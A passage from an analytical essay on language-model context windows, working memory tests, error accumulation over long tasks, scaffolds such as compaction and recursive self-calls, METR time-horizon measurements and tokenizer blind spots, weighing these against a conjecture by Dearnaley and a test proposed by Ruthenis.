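Half of the proof is easy, because a Turing machine can imitate the transformer by keeping the latest tokens on its tape. For the other half, Li and Wang used a Post machine, which keeps its data in a queue. At each step it removes the front symbol and adds a new one at the back. A sliding window works the same way, since the oldest token drops out whenever the model writes a new one. The transformer only has to read the oldest token, which holds the next symbol, and the newest, which records the machine's state. One layer with one attention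 operation can do this.

To change a symbol in the middle of the queue, the machine has to copy every symbol ahead of it to the back. Suppose a calculation takes a million steps but never needs more than 1,000 symbols of memory. Merrill and Sabharwal's construction keeps every step in the context window, so it needs a window of about a million tokens. Li and Wang's needs a window of only about 1,000 tokens, but it may write a billion tokens in total, because each step can require cycling through the whole queue.

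Their transformer's window and position encoding have to grow with the input, so it is not quite a single model. Cui, Wei and He (2026), in *Position*, object that such results describe a family of models, whereas people use one model with a fixed maximum window. What such a model can compute depends on what the surrounding software does when the window is full. If the software replaces old text with a summary, the memory stays the same size however long the input is, so the system can't check whether two arbitrarily long strings match. If it keeps the overflow in a queue, the memory grows with the input. If the model can freely read and write external storage, the system can compute anything a computer can.

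So a fixed model needs software around it for large enough problems. But this only weakly supports Dearnaley's second claim, because the size at which the model needs that software can be very large. A million tokens from a vocabulary of 100,000 carry nearly 17 million bits, or about two megabytes. That is little memory for a computer, but a million tokens can hold the text of seven or eight novels.

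### Working days in a million tokens

We can estimate how much human deliberation would fit into such a window. Suppose that someone talks silently to themselves throughout an eight-hour working day at 150 words a minute, an ordinary speaking speed, and that an English word takes 4/3 of a token on average. This comes to

150 × 4/3 × 60 × 8 = 96,000 tokens a day

A million tokens would then hold a little over ten working days, while the windows of about 100,000 tokens that did not impress Ruthenis in 2023 would have held about one day.

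Both the speed and the number of hours are uncertain. Speaking speed is a reasonable guess for the speed of inner speech in full words. In the three experiments of *Dissociable pupil-linked arousal during overt and inner speech*, people counted silently and aloud. Those who counted fast aloud also counted fast silently, and people got further when counting silently in only one experiment.

Korba (1990) found a far higher rate. People solved verbal problems in their heads, reported the clipped inner speech they had used, and then expanded it into a full statement of their strategy. Based on these full statements, their thinking was equivalent to more than 4,000 words a minute. Some of those words may describe reasons people added only afterwards, and nobody solves puzzles at full speed all day, so this rate is best treated as an upper limit.

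The psychologist Bernard Baars claimed that inner speech "goes on all the time", according to *What the neurocognitive study of inner language reveals about our inner space*. Russell Hurlburt, who has studied inner experience for 50 years, said in Popular Science's *Not everyone has an internal monologue* that almost everybody mistakenly believes this about themselves.

| Assumption | Tokens per eight-hour day | How long a million tokens last |
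| --- | --- | --- |
| Speaking speed, a quarter of the time | 24,000 | 42 working days |
| Speaking speed, all the time | 96,000 | 10 working days |
| Korba's rate, all the time | 2,560,000 | 3 hours |

The range is so wide mainly because inner speech is often abbreviated. Alderson-Day and Fernyhough (2015), in *Inner Speech*, distinguish an expanded form, which resembles conversation, from a condensed form close to "thinking in pure meanings". To someone looking for a job, the word "interview" may stand for worry, hope and the need to prepare. A model may need to write out much more of such a thought to act on it.

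Inner speech also leaves out visual thinking, which is much of what people do when they arrange furniture or read a graph. Psychologists usually assume that people hold visual information in a separate part of working memory. The estimate also excludes everything a person reads and hears, but a model has to fit its reading into the same window as its thoughts. A 90,000-word book takes 120,000 tokens, more than a full day of inner speech at speaking speed.

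But after ten days, people remember a few conclusions and hardly any of the words that led to them. The estimate therefore shows how much text human-like deliberation might produce, which is much more than a person needs to retain.

### The cost of a full window

The cost of attention grows with the square of the text's length. The dimensions of Llama 3.1 70B, the model from which Binz and colleagues made Centaur, show when this begins to matter. It has 80 layers with 64 attention operations each, which work on lists of 128 numbers. For each earlier token, an operation needs 128 multiplications to compute the score and another 128 to mix in the value. Each earlier token therefore adds

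80 × 64 × 256 ≈ 1.3 million

multiplications to a forward pass. The rest of the pass takes about 70 billion, roughly one for each weight. Attention overtakes everything else combined once there are about 53,000 earlier tokens.

If this model's window could be extended to a million tokens, reading a text of that length would take over 50 times as much computation as reading one of 100,000 tokens. Reading ten separate texts of 100,000 tokens would take less than a fifth as much computation as reading the single long one.

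The stored keys and values grow only in proportion to length, but they take up a lot of space to begin with. In Llama 3.1 70B, groups of eight attention operations share the same keys and values, which leaves

2 × 80 × 8 × 128 = 163,840

numbers per token, or about 0.33 megabytes at two bytes each. A million tokens would take 328 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's weights, and the hardware would have to go through all of it to produce each new token. Developers can reduce these costs, for example by having some layers attend only to recent tokens, but those layers then can't look up older text directly.

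A scaffold that divides long work among several shorter contexts can save a lot of money, as Dearnaley expected. The quality of the work falls more when the model more often needs to connect information split across those contexts.

### Large storage, weak control

A model's context window holds thousands of times more information than human working memory, but psychologists also count manipulating information as part of working memory. *Strong Memory, Weak Control* (de Langis, Park and colleagues, 2026) used standard psychological tasks to test both storage and manipulation in six open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters.

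In the simplest task, the model repeats a list of digits, and in another it repeats them in reverse. The operation span task alternates numbers to remember with sums to check. In an *n*-back task, the model sees letters one at a time and says whether each matches the one *n* turns earlier. The last task in the table, the Wisconsin card sorting task, tests flexibility more than memory. The model has to sort cards by number, colour or shape, but is told only whether each choice was right. It has to work out the rule from this feedback and notice when the rule changes.

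| Task | Models | People (approximate) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Repeat 50 digits | 99–100% | 0% |
| Repeat 15 digits in reverse | 0–83% | 0% |
| Operation span | 92–99% | 53% |
| 2-back | 68–89% | 91% |
| 3-back | 67–85% | 75% |
| Card sorting | 12–32% | 77% |

Models could store far more digits than people, but their lead shrank or disappeared when they had to manipulate them. Reversing 15 digits takes no more storage than repeating them. One likely reason models do worse at reversing is that they get less practice at it, since text often repeats earlier passages in order but very rarely backwards.

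The most striking result is that none of the six models beat chance at card sorting when given the instructions that people get. Picking one of the three rules at random each time would be right about a third of the time. All the feedback was in the context window, so the models weren't short of information. Explaining a strategy helped some models, but the best reached only 52%.

Models also had trouble ignoring irrelevant letters. When asked to respond to the middle letter of a row while the surrounding letters signaled the opposite response, they were right only 40–60% of the time, compared with over 90% for people. Written reasoning helped a great deal on this task, raising one version of Llama from 47% to 91%, though reasoning models often wrote thousands of tokens on a choice that takes a person half a second. In card sorting, reasoning brought little or no improvement, and models often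 hadn't finished reasoning after 30,000 tokens.

All these models were small or came from 2024, and today's leading models may do much better. But the results are a good reason not to assume that a model that can hold a lot of information can also control how it uses it. Simulating a person would also require making the model forget, since most people can't repeat 50 digits after hearing them once.

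### Finding a sentence in a long text

The context window size that developers advertise is the amount of text a model accepts, but how much of that text the model can use depends on the task. In 2024, researchers reserved the term "long-context" for models with windows of at least 128,000 tokens, and Google's Gemini could reportedly take several million.

The classic test hides one sentence, the "needle", in a long, irrelevant text, the "haystack", and asks a question about the needle. *VTCBench* (2025) describes this as useful for checking that a context window basically works, but not for testing whether a model understands the text in it. *One Thousand and One Pairs* (2024) points out that the needle usually stands out because it is unrelated to the text around it. A sentence about sandwiches is easy to spot in an essay about software companies, particularly if the question also mentions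 sandwiches.

The NoLiMa test removes matching words between the question and the text that answers it. *Tagging-Augmented Generation* (2025) gives an example in which Yuki lives next to the Semper Opera House, and the question is which character has been to Dresden. Answering it requires knowing that this opera house is in Dresden. The sentence about Yuki also comes before the question, so the model processes it with no indication that the city will matter.

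Two small models tested in *Query-Guided RoPE Modulation for Lost-in-the-Middle Mitigation in Long-Context LLMs* (2026) show how much harder this is:

| Model and test | 4,000 tokens | 16,000 | 32,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-7B, ordinary questions | 86.4% | 80.8% | 77.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, NoLiMa | 36.7% | 27.2% | 17.2% |
| Qwen3-4B, ordinary questions | 85.2% | 77.0% | 75.4% |
| Qwen3-4B, NoLiMa | 30.6% | 10.3% | 4.0% |

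When the context grew from 4,000 to 32,000 tokens, both models lost about a tenth of their score on ordinary questions but over half of it on NoLiMa. The study's new method, which adjusts how the model encodes positions according to the question, raised Qwen2.5-7B's NoLiMa score at 32,000 tokens to 29.1%, so the model already had some of the missing ability. Larger models should do better because they know more about things like opera houses, so these scores are a poor guide to the best models of 2026. The difference between the two tests matters more, because someone who tried only the easier one would greatly overestimate the usable context length.

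Other tests require the model to tell similar items apart or to combine many of them. According to *Understanding Axes of Difficulty For Long Context Tasks Via PredicateLongBench* (2026), OpenAI's MRCR hides several needles, while Graphwalks tests whether a model can reason over several steps by following links scattered through the text. For *One Thousand and One Pairs*, people who had read a novel wrote pairs of nearly identical statements about it, one true and one false. A statement may depend on events from many chapters, so a model can't always check it by finding one sentence.

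When a model fails one of these tests, it may have missed the relevant passage or found it and reasoned badly. *The Bottleneck Is Retrieval, Not Reading* (2026) separates these causes by having models cite the sentence that supports their answer, in texts of up to a million characters. It attributes the failures mainly to not finding the passage. If retrieval were the only problem, a model that could find everything it needed would do as well with a long text as with a short one.

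### When length alone does harm

At least some models answer questions less accurately in a long context, even when they can retrieve all the information they need. Du, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Context Length Alone Hurts LLM Performance Despite Perfect Retrieval*, took short problems in mathematics, general knowledge and programming, and inserted irrelevant text between the information and the question. They separately checked whether the model could repeat the whole problem word for word. With 30,000 tokens, Llama 3.1 8B could repeat 970 of 1,000 general-knowledge questions perfectly, yet its accuracy in answering them fell by 24.2%.

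Du and colleagues replaced the irrelevant essays with blank spaces, because the essays might have distracted the model. In one case, the prompt stated that x1 = 100, x2 = x1 and x3 = x2 + 46, with 25,000 spaces before the question. The model correctly wrote that x2 equals 100, but three lines later it wrote that x3 couldn't be found because x2 was unknown.

They then blocked attention to the filler altogether, so that the model saw exactly the same words as in the short version, only further apart. Llama still got much worse:

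| Task | No filler | 30,000 blocked tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Adding three numbers from a list | 97.0% | 47.0% |
| School mathematics | 86.1% | 66.5% |
| General knowledge | 62.8% | 41.7% |
| Programming | 57.3% | 7.3% |

Blocking the filler tests the effect of the distance between the information and the question more than the effect of the context's length. But when Du and colleagues put all the spaces at the start, so that the information was right next to the question, accuracy still fell by up to 20%.

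A likely cause is that models see few training examples in which related pieces of text are so far apart. If so, better training should help, and the larger commercial models in the study did decline less. With 30,000 spaces, GPT-4o lost 7 points in school mathematics and nothing in adding numbers, while Gemini 2.0 gained 6 points in mathematics. The results for Claude are hard to trust, because its figures for adding numbers and for programming are identical at every length. All of these models date from 2024 or early 2025, so the study shows that length alone can harm performance, but not whether it still does in the newest models.

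Even for GPT-4o, combining information from a long text was harder than finding an answer in one document. In a test where the answer was in one of many documents, its accuracy fell only from 90.4% with 4,000 tokens to 88.2% with 128,000. In a second test, where it might need more than one document, its accuracy fell from 71.2% to 63.2%.

Du and colleagues' remedy was to have the model copy out the relevant information, then give it the problem again in a fresh context with only that copy. With over 26,000 tokens of essays, this raised a small Mistral model's accuracy in school mathematics from 35.5% to 66.7%. GPT-4o gained up to 4 points on the second document test. This scaffold takes only two calls to the same model, but it works only if the model copies out everything it needs.

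*UNREAL* (2026) likewise found that a model did better on a set of long-text tasks when it read selected passages instead of the full text. But search programs pick passages that resemble the question, and on NoLiMa, irrelevant passages chosen this way hurt performance more than the same number of random ones, even though the passage with the answer was always present.

### Old values that get in the way

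Similar items are especially troublesome when one replaces another. Suppose a patient's notes give a blood pressure of 120 on arrival, 128 ten minutes later and 125 on discharge. To report the latest value, a model has to use 125 and ignore the other two, which have the same label. When older memories get in the way of newer ones like this, psychologists call it proactive interference.

In *Unable to Forget*, Wang and Sun (2025) gave models long streams of such updates. The streams contained 46 categories, such as "visual art" and "landform", and each category received between 3 and 400 values in turn, mixed in with those of the other categories. The models then had to give the last value in each category. Accuracy fell by roughly the same amount each time the number of updates doubled, and it approached zero for many models.

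The type of error also changed with the number of updates. When there were few, wrong answers were usually values from shortly before the final one. As updates increased, wrong answers tended to come from much earlier in the stream, and eventually the models often gave values that had never appeared.

More updates also make a longer text, so Wang and Sun ran another experiment with texts of constant length. All 46 categories received the same number of updates, but the model had to report on only some of them. Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy was almost perfect when it reported on two categories and below 5% when it reported on all 46, a difference that the length of the text can't explain.

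Among 30 open models, larger ones resisted interference better, but context window size made no detectable difference. Telling the models to ignore earlier values barely helped. This analysis left out reasoning models, most of which took too long to finish the task. A reasoning model could in principle write out the current values as it went through the stream, so the results apply best to models that answer directly.

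*Learning to Forget* (2026) blames attention itself, because every stored key and value takes part in every attention computation and nothing selectively suppresses the outdated ones. That is a little too strong, since a model can give an old value a weight very close to zero. But it has to do so for every old value at once. Suppose the score of the current value is higher than the scores of *m* outdated ones by *a*. By the formula for attention, the current value's weight is

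eᵃ ÷ (eᵃ + m)

If *a* is 4, the current value gets 96% of the weight when there are two old values, but only 12% when there are 399. If *a* is 8, the current value still gets 88% with 399 old values. Through the middle of its range, this weight drops by a similar amount each time *m* doubles, much like the accuracy that Wang and Sun measured. Real models combine thousands of attention operations, so this is only a sketch, but it suggests that a larger model might do better because it may have learned to separate current values from outdated ones more sharply, and that a longer window wouldn't help because it only adds room for more outdated values.

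Wang and Sun compare this limit to human working memory, and people with a larger working memory do resist interference better. However, people's accuracy usually levels off after a certain number of updates, probably because they detach the old value from its label before they attach the new one, while a model keeps all the old values in its context. People are still not better at this task overall, because a model can hold far more, and nobody could keep 46 current values in mind without notes.

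Ordinary software can also clear outdated information. A scaffold could keep a table with one line for each category and overwrite the line whenever a new value arrives. The model would then have to read 46 current lines instead of 18,400 updates. But the programmer has to know in advance what counts as an update. This is simple for blood pressure but harder for a month of research, where an early assumption may become outdated because of a result that never mentions it.

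## Keeping a line of thought going for hours or days

A model with all its notes in context may still fail at a month of research, because it has to take thousands of steps and get most of them right. Dearnaley thought models might need scaffolding to simulate System 2 "over significant periods", mainly because they were too inconsistent to keep going.

If a model gets each step right with probability *p*, makes independent errors and never repairs one, it completes *n* steps with probability *pⁿ* (hence the 37% for a hundred steps at 99%). Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turned this formula round to find how many steps a model can complete with a given probability *s*:

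n = ln s ÷ ln p

A model that gets each step right 99% of the time has an even chance of completing 69 steps. At 99.9%, it has an even chance of completing 693, and an even chance of completing 1,000 requires about 99.93%. Going from 99% to 99.9% adds only 0.9 percentage points on a test of single steps, but it lets the model complete tasks ten times as long with the same chance of success. Progress can therefore look slow on short tests while the length of the tasks models can complete grows quickly.

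Real work differs from this calculation in two ways. Many errors do little harm because somebody or something catches them. A programmer who mistypes a variable's name, for example, sees an error message and fixes the typo in a minute. Other errors lead to more errors, as when someone makes a wrong assumption on Monday and uses it in every calculation until Friday.

### Mistakes that make further mistakes likelier

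Sinha and colleagues tested long execution on a task that needs no planning or outside knowledge. Each model got a list of common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn it received one word, looked up the number and added it to a running total, without writing its reasoning. All but the two smallest models were almost perfect in the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, was more likely than not to have made a mistake within 15 turns.

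The models also became less accurate from turn to turn. To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the models' earlier answers with artificial ones and varied how many were wrong. When all the earlier answers were right, models with over 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect, but small models still did worse in turn 100 than in turn 1 because the text was longer. All the models, including the large ones, became less accurate as the share of wrong earlier answers rose. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning.

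We would expect this from a simulator of writers. A page with many wrong sums probably comes from someone who is bad at sums, so the most likely continuation contains another wrong sum. Larger models are better at picking up such cues, which may be why size didn't help. People, by contrast, usually get better at a simple task as they repeat it.

Self-conditioning, in which each error makes the next more likely, matters most in work where mistakes can be fixed. If a task requires every step to be right, the first error ruins it, and later ones can't make it worse. In ordinary work, a checker that can handle one error an hour may fall behind as errors become more frequent.

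Reasoning models showed little self-conditioning. Qwen3 models that reasoned before each answer were as accurate in turn 100 as they were with a clean history, even when every earlier answer was wrong. Reinforcement learning may have trained them to produce the right answer rather than a likely continuation. The software also removed their reasoning from previous turns, and their new reasoning didn't refer to their earlier answers. Deleting the history, a very simple scaffold, also reduced self-conditioning in models without reasoning, while asking them to check their own answers didn't fully solve the problem.

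Reasoning also let models take many more steps in one response. The researchers gave each model many words at once and measured the longest list it could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. DeepSeek-V3 couldn't manage four words when it answered directly, but R1 managed over 100. Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 120, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and GPT-5 2,176. If errors were independent, GPT-5's result would mean about one error in 10,000 steps.

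That is far more reliable than anything Dearnaley could have used in 2023, but the task is unusually easy because the model has the whole plan and can add the numbers in any order or in groups. In a research project, a model has to work out the next step from the result of the last one, and may not know how many steps there will be.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

Conversations can go wrong after far fewer than 100 turns. A user might ask for a program that sorts a list of names, then mention that some names are missing, and then that the surname should come first. Laban and Hayashi (2025) simulated such conversations with 15 models in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*. On six kinds of task, the models did 39% worse on average than when they received complete instructions at the start. Their best performance fell only somewhat, but they became much less reliable and usually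 didn't recover from mistakes.

Laban and Hayashi blame the models' unreliability. In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) argue that the models have the necessary ability but misunderstand what the user wants. Their method for correcting these misunderstandings recovered much of the lost performance in several models, which suggests that a scaffold can help. For a long project, it makes little difference which explanation is right, because a person who hires an assistant expects the assistant to revise an early guess when new instructions contradict it. That requires both understanding the instructions and abandoning the guess.

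### Shortening, storing and delegating

Scaffolds for long tasks have to select what goes into the model's context at each step. The most common approach is compaction, which replaces the older part of a long context with a summary.

The model must choose what to leave out of the summary before it is clear what will matter. An odd warning on the first day of debugging may look irrelevant until the third day. Repeated compaction makes losing such a detail more likely. If each summary has a 90% chance of keeping it, it has only a 35% chance of surviving ten rounds.

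Stored notes avoid part of this loss because their wording stays the same, however much work the model does before rereading them. But the model can use only what it saved and later retrieves, and everything it retrieves takes up space in the context window again.

The main model writes an instruction for part of the work, and the program gives it to a sub-agent, a second copy of the model that starts with an empty context. The sub-agent might read 50 files to find out where an application saves its settings, then send back one sentence. This keeps the main model's context short, but leaves out anything else the sub-agent found. The sub-agent's context also lacks the reason the question matters, unless the instruction includes it. The main model usually has to write each instruction, so it can easily delegate ten jobs but not 10,000.

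### Letting a model call itself from a program

Recursive language models remove that last restriction. In *Recursive Language Models*, Zhang, Kraska and Khattab (2025) store the user's text as a variable in a programming environment instead of putting it in the context window. The model receives only the text's length, its opening and instructions for accessing it. The model then writes code that reads parts of the text, and this code can call the model again on any part.

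Suppose the text is a list of 10,000 questions, and the user wants to know how many of them are about places. The model might write:

```
labels = []
for part in split(text, 50 lines each):
    labels += ask_model("Label each question by topic", part)
Final = count(labels, "place")
```

The environment runs this code and makes 200 separate calls, each with only 50 questions. The labels go into a variable, so they don't fill up the main model's context either. The model sees only a short extract of anything the code prints. It can then write more code, and the loop ends when the variable *Final* has a value. The calls may also be recursive, so a part that is still too long goes through the same procedure. *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (2026) describes a related design as a stack of frames, in which the model sees only the top frame and passes only its answer down to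 the frame below.

Zhang and colleagues compared several scaffolds around GPT-5, whose context window holds 272,000 tokens. The scores are percentages, and those in the last column combine how complete and how accurate the model's list of pairs was.

| Method | Questions about code (23,000 to 4.2 million tokens) | Research in 1,000 documents (6 to 11 million) | Using nearly every line (131,000) | Using nearly every pair of lines (32,000) |
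| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 alone | 24.0 | 0.0 | 44.0 | 0.1 |
| Compaction | 58.0 | 70.5 | 46.0 | 0.1 |
| Agent with a search tool | 22.0 | 51.0 | 38.0 | 24.7 |
| Agent with sub-agents, text in the window | 24.0 | 0.0 | 40.0 | 28.4 |
| OpenCode, text in a file | 64.0 | 94.0 | 52.0 | 4.8 |
| Recursive model, calls switched off | 58.0 | 88.0 | 36.0 | 43.9 |
| Recursive model, one level of calls | 62.0 | 91.3 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
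| Recursive model, up to three levels | 58.0 | 92.0 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

When the task was to find information in a very long text, most of the gain came from keeping the text out of the context window. OpenCode, an ordinary coding agent with the text in a file, did as well as the recursive model or slightly better. Recursion helped when the answer depended on nearly every line or every pair of lines. The texts for both of those tasks fit easily into GPT-5's window, yet both GPT-5 alone and compaction scored almost nothing on the task that involved pairs.

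The comparison is somewhat unfair to compaction. To save money, the researchers used GPT-5-nano, the smallest model in the family, to write the summaries, while the recursive model used the larger GPT-5-mini for its calls. In a second set of tests with Qwen3-Coder, one level of recursion still beat compaction on all four tasks, but by only about four to seven points on three of them.

On the two tasks that fit into the window, the recursive model cost two to three times as much as GPT-5 alone, on average. Much of the expense came from a few runs where it struggled to find an answer, and the median run was cheaper. Performance also depends heavily on how well the model divides up the work at the start. Qwen3-Coder often wrote faulty code, and more levels of recursion spread these faults to more calls. Its score on the task that uses nearly every line fell from 48% with one level to 32% with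 three.

A connection between two parts of a text can also be lost if no single call includes both, so it is important to test the method on problems whose parts depend on one another. On one such set of problems, GPT-5.2 scored 38.7% by itself and 50.6% as a recursive model. The recursive setup raised its chess score from 36.6% to 93.0% but lowered its mathematics score from 26.0% to 5.6%. When people added hints about how to divide the problems, the overall score rose to 65.6% and the mathematics score to 32.0%.

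The scaffold let the model keep many lines of work apart, but the model still needed the skill to use it, which can come from training. After Zhang and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-8B, on 1,000 examples of another model working this way, it improved by a median of 28% on the four tasks and worked more than three times as fast. As models learn such methods, it becomes harder to tell which part of the deliberation comes from the scaffold.

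### Measuring tasks in human time

Reading a text of ten million tokens isn't necessarily a long piece of thinking, because a thousand people could each read part of it. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, excludes such work from its measure of task length, so it treats 1,000 separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done 1,000 times. Its typical long task is more like fixing a complicated program, where each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who knows what has already failed.

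METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it turns such tasks into a single number. METR pays people with about five years' experience in software, machine learning or computer security to do each task as quickly as they can, and averages the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has to estimate the time instead. A model then tries each task six times, and METR fits a curve to its successes and failures. We can write the curve as

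P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

where *t* is the time a person needs, *b* determines how steeply success falls, and *h* is the 50% time horizon, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time.

The horizon measures whether a model can do a job, not how long the model works on it. When models complete a task, they are typically several times faster than people, partly because they often write a program in one go and have less to look up. A model could therefore have a horizon of a month without thinking for a month or going through any of the stages a person would.

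*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's original paper on the method, found in 2025 that horizons had doubled about every seven months since 2019. The journalist Timothy B. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, lists most of these values, and Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* gives the last one:

| Model | 50% time horizon |
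| --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 | 30 seconds |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 4 minutes |
| o1 (December 2024) | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 3 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12 hours |
| Claude Mythos Preview (METR's estimate of May 2026) | roughly 16 hours |

The latest values are very uncertain. For Claude Opus 4.6, METR's range is 5 to 66 hours. METR needs tasks that a model fails in order to estimate its horizon, and it was running out of them. When it added Mythos Preview, it warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its tasks.

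In November 2026, METR published *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update with longer and more open-ended tasks. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon doubles every 3.6 months. Faisal relies on a report in The Information, so these figures are second-hand, but a working week would be more than twice the estimate for Mythos Preview.

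METR always tests a model inside a scaffold, so the rising horizons don't show that bare models can now deliberate for days. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Marcus thinks much of the recent improvement probably comes from harnesses, automatic checks, and tools such as code interpreters. If Marcus is right, the trend supports Dearnaley's claim about scaffolding as much as it counts against Dearnaley's worry about consistency.

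### Half the time, or four times in five

Marcus also objects that success half the time is a low standard. Horizons are much shorter at an 80% success rate. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model a horizon of 4 hours 49 minutes at 50%, but 27 minutes at 80%. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would require many more tasks, most of them very short, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result.

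Independent errors at a constant rate would produce a smaller gap. A model that failed this way would have a 50% horizon about three times its 80% horizon, because ln 0.5 ÷ ln 0.8 is 3.1. For Claude Opus 4.5, it was nearly 11 times as long. By METR's curve, doubling the length of a task from 4 hours 49 minutes would lower this model's chance of success from 50% to about 40%, whereas independent errors would lower it to 25%.

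So length alone can't be what defeats the model. METR found that on tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. Some tasks evidently contain something the model can't do, however short they are, and longer tasks are more likely to contain it. (For Mythos Preview, 16 hours at 50% and about 4 hours at 80% are closer to the pattern of independent errors, but the 16 hours are at the limit of what METR could measure.)

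OpenAI's records of its own research show the same pattern. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that OpenAI's agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks without human intervention in October 2026, up from 23% in March. For four-to-eight-hour tasks, the share was 35%, up from 13%. If errors were independent, doubling the length would have cut October's share to about 21%. The kind of work mattered more than the length, since agents succeeded at 79% of attempts to monitor a training run but only 25% of attempts to write software for running models.

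These figures also suggest a much shorter horizon than METR's. Agents that complete 46% of two-to-four-hour tasks have a 50% horizon of around two or three hours, whereas METR's tests reportedly put it at a week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam finds 80% horizons of about nine minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after allowing for ambiguous instructions and faulty tools. He calculates that projections from METR's chart are 33 to 41 times too high for such work.

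Part of this difference comes from whose working times are measured. METR's contractors start each task without background, while a company's researchers know their own programs well and may need a tenth of the time. METR's tasks are also tidier. Witkin points out in *Against the METR graph* that a program can score all of them, none involves working with others, and a mistake does little harm in most of them. METR says much the same, and has found that models do worse on messier tasks and when people judge the work as a whole.

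The trend matters more for the conjecture than the exact number of hours. Both METR's tests and OpenAI's records show models completing longer work than they did six months earlier. But OpenAI's records also suggest that a model that fails at a day's work may lack a particular skill, such as designing an experiment, rather than the ability to keep going.

### Ruthenis's test

In the thread under *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, another participant asked Ruthenis what result would change his mind. Ruthenis described an AI that runs into an unsolved mathematical problem while writing a large piece of analytical software. It recognises the problem, where a weaker system would make up a solution or use a familiar method that doesn't fit. It then works out the missing theory, deals with further problems that come up along the way, and ideally designs tests to look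 for faults in its results. The new ideas build on one another in layers and fit the needs of the software, and the finished program works about as well as one written by a human programmer.

He added that a single success wouldn't count. AIs would have to do this as easily as GPT-4 could write a graduate-level essay, and in most fields, though he would accept failures in some.

Ruthenis insisted on independence because people can supply the intelligence without noticing. He imagined trillions of people who each generate random text a million times a second and publish only the texts that contain important proofs. They would make real discoveries, but the generator would deserve none of the credit. He thought discoveries with language models would be a milder case of the same thing, as long as people decided what the model worked on and which results to keep.

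The other participant objected that very few people could pass this test without help. Ruthenis agreed that the bar was high and said he wasn't happy about it. An accountant who spends a month finding an error in a company's books is using System 2 over a significant period, but would certainly fail the test. So a model could fail even if it could simulate most people's long deliberation, though passing would refute most of Ruthenis's original position.

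METR's new tasks come close to the parts of the test that require judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR had models design new evaluations of AI, and its staff considered none of them useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. According to TechRadar, OpenAI's agents similarly struggle with research judgement and planning experiments, and work that looks finished may contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct. An agent that can't tell sound results from unsound ones can't safely build further theory on them.

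Models have come closest to what Ruthenis asked for in mathematics, because a program can often check the answer and reinforcement learning works well there. But if mathematicians chose the problem, even a correct proof of an open problem covers only the middle of his test, because the model didn't have to discover, while working on something else, that it needed a theorem nobody had. If people also ran the model many times and picked the best attempts, they did some of the work Ruthenis wanted the AI to do, though less of it if a proof-checking program made the selection.

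The new mathematics that models produced in 2026 must also meet these conditions, and some of it is still unverified. An unverified proof is particularly weak evidence here because later results in Ruthenis's test depend on earlier ones, so one false early lemma can invalidate everything the model has built on it, including the software.

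## Blind spots in spelling, counting and reversed facts

A model may get a question wrong because its training data never contained the answer, or because its design keeps it from using what the data did contain. If a model can't name the winner of a village chess tournament because the result wasn't in its training data, adding a newspaper report of the tournament would fix the problem. An architectural blind spot is a failure caused by how the model is built or trained, and more data of the same kind doesn't remove it. To identify one, we need a reason to expect the failure from the model's design, and evidence that the failure becomes less common when the design changes but the data doesn't.

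A model's score can improve while a blind spot remains, hidden by the training data. A model that has often read that "strawberry" contains three r's can repeat this and still miscount the letters in a word whose spelling nobody has discussed.

The conjecture doesn't specify the blind spots. Another comment, apparently also by Dearnaley, gives examples of weaknesses that models have and people don't, including counting and the way models represent the characters in words.

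### Letters and digits inside tokens

A tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, often puts several letters or digits into one token:

| Text | Tokens |
| --- | --- |
| strawberry | st / raw / berry |
| 123456 | 123 / 456 |
| 1234567 | 123 / 456 / 7 |
| 1,234,567 | 1 / , / 234 / , / 567 |

GPT-4o splits "strawberry" into "st", "raw" and "berry". (*Can ChatGPT Learn to Count Letters?* (2025) gives the first piece as "str", but then the word would have four r's.) The model gets a list of numbers for each piece, and the list for "berry" need not show that it contains two r's. To count the r's in "strawberry", the model must have learned that the pieces contain zero, one and two r's, and then add these up. *CUTE* (2024), a test of what models know about their tokens, points out that models can only infer spelling from the text they train on.

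Tokenizing numbers causes a different problem. According to *IGC* (2025), Llama 3.1 8B groups digits in threes from the left. In 123456 the token "456" stands for 456, but in 1234567 it stands for 4,560. The model has to determine a number's length before it can determine each token's value, and when it adds these two numbers, their tokens don't line up by place value.

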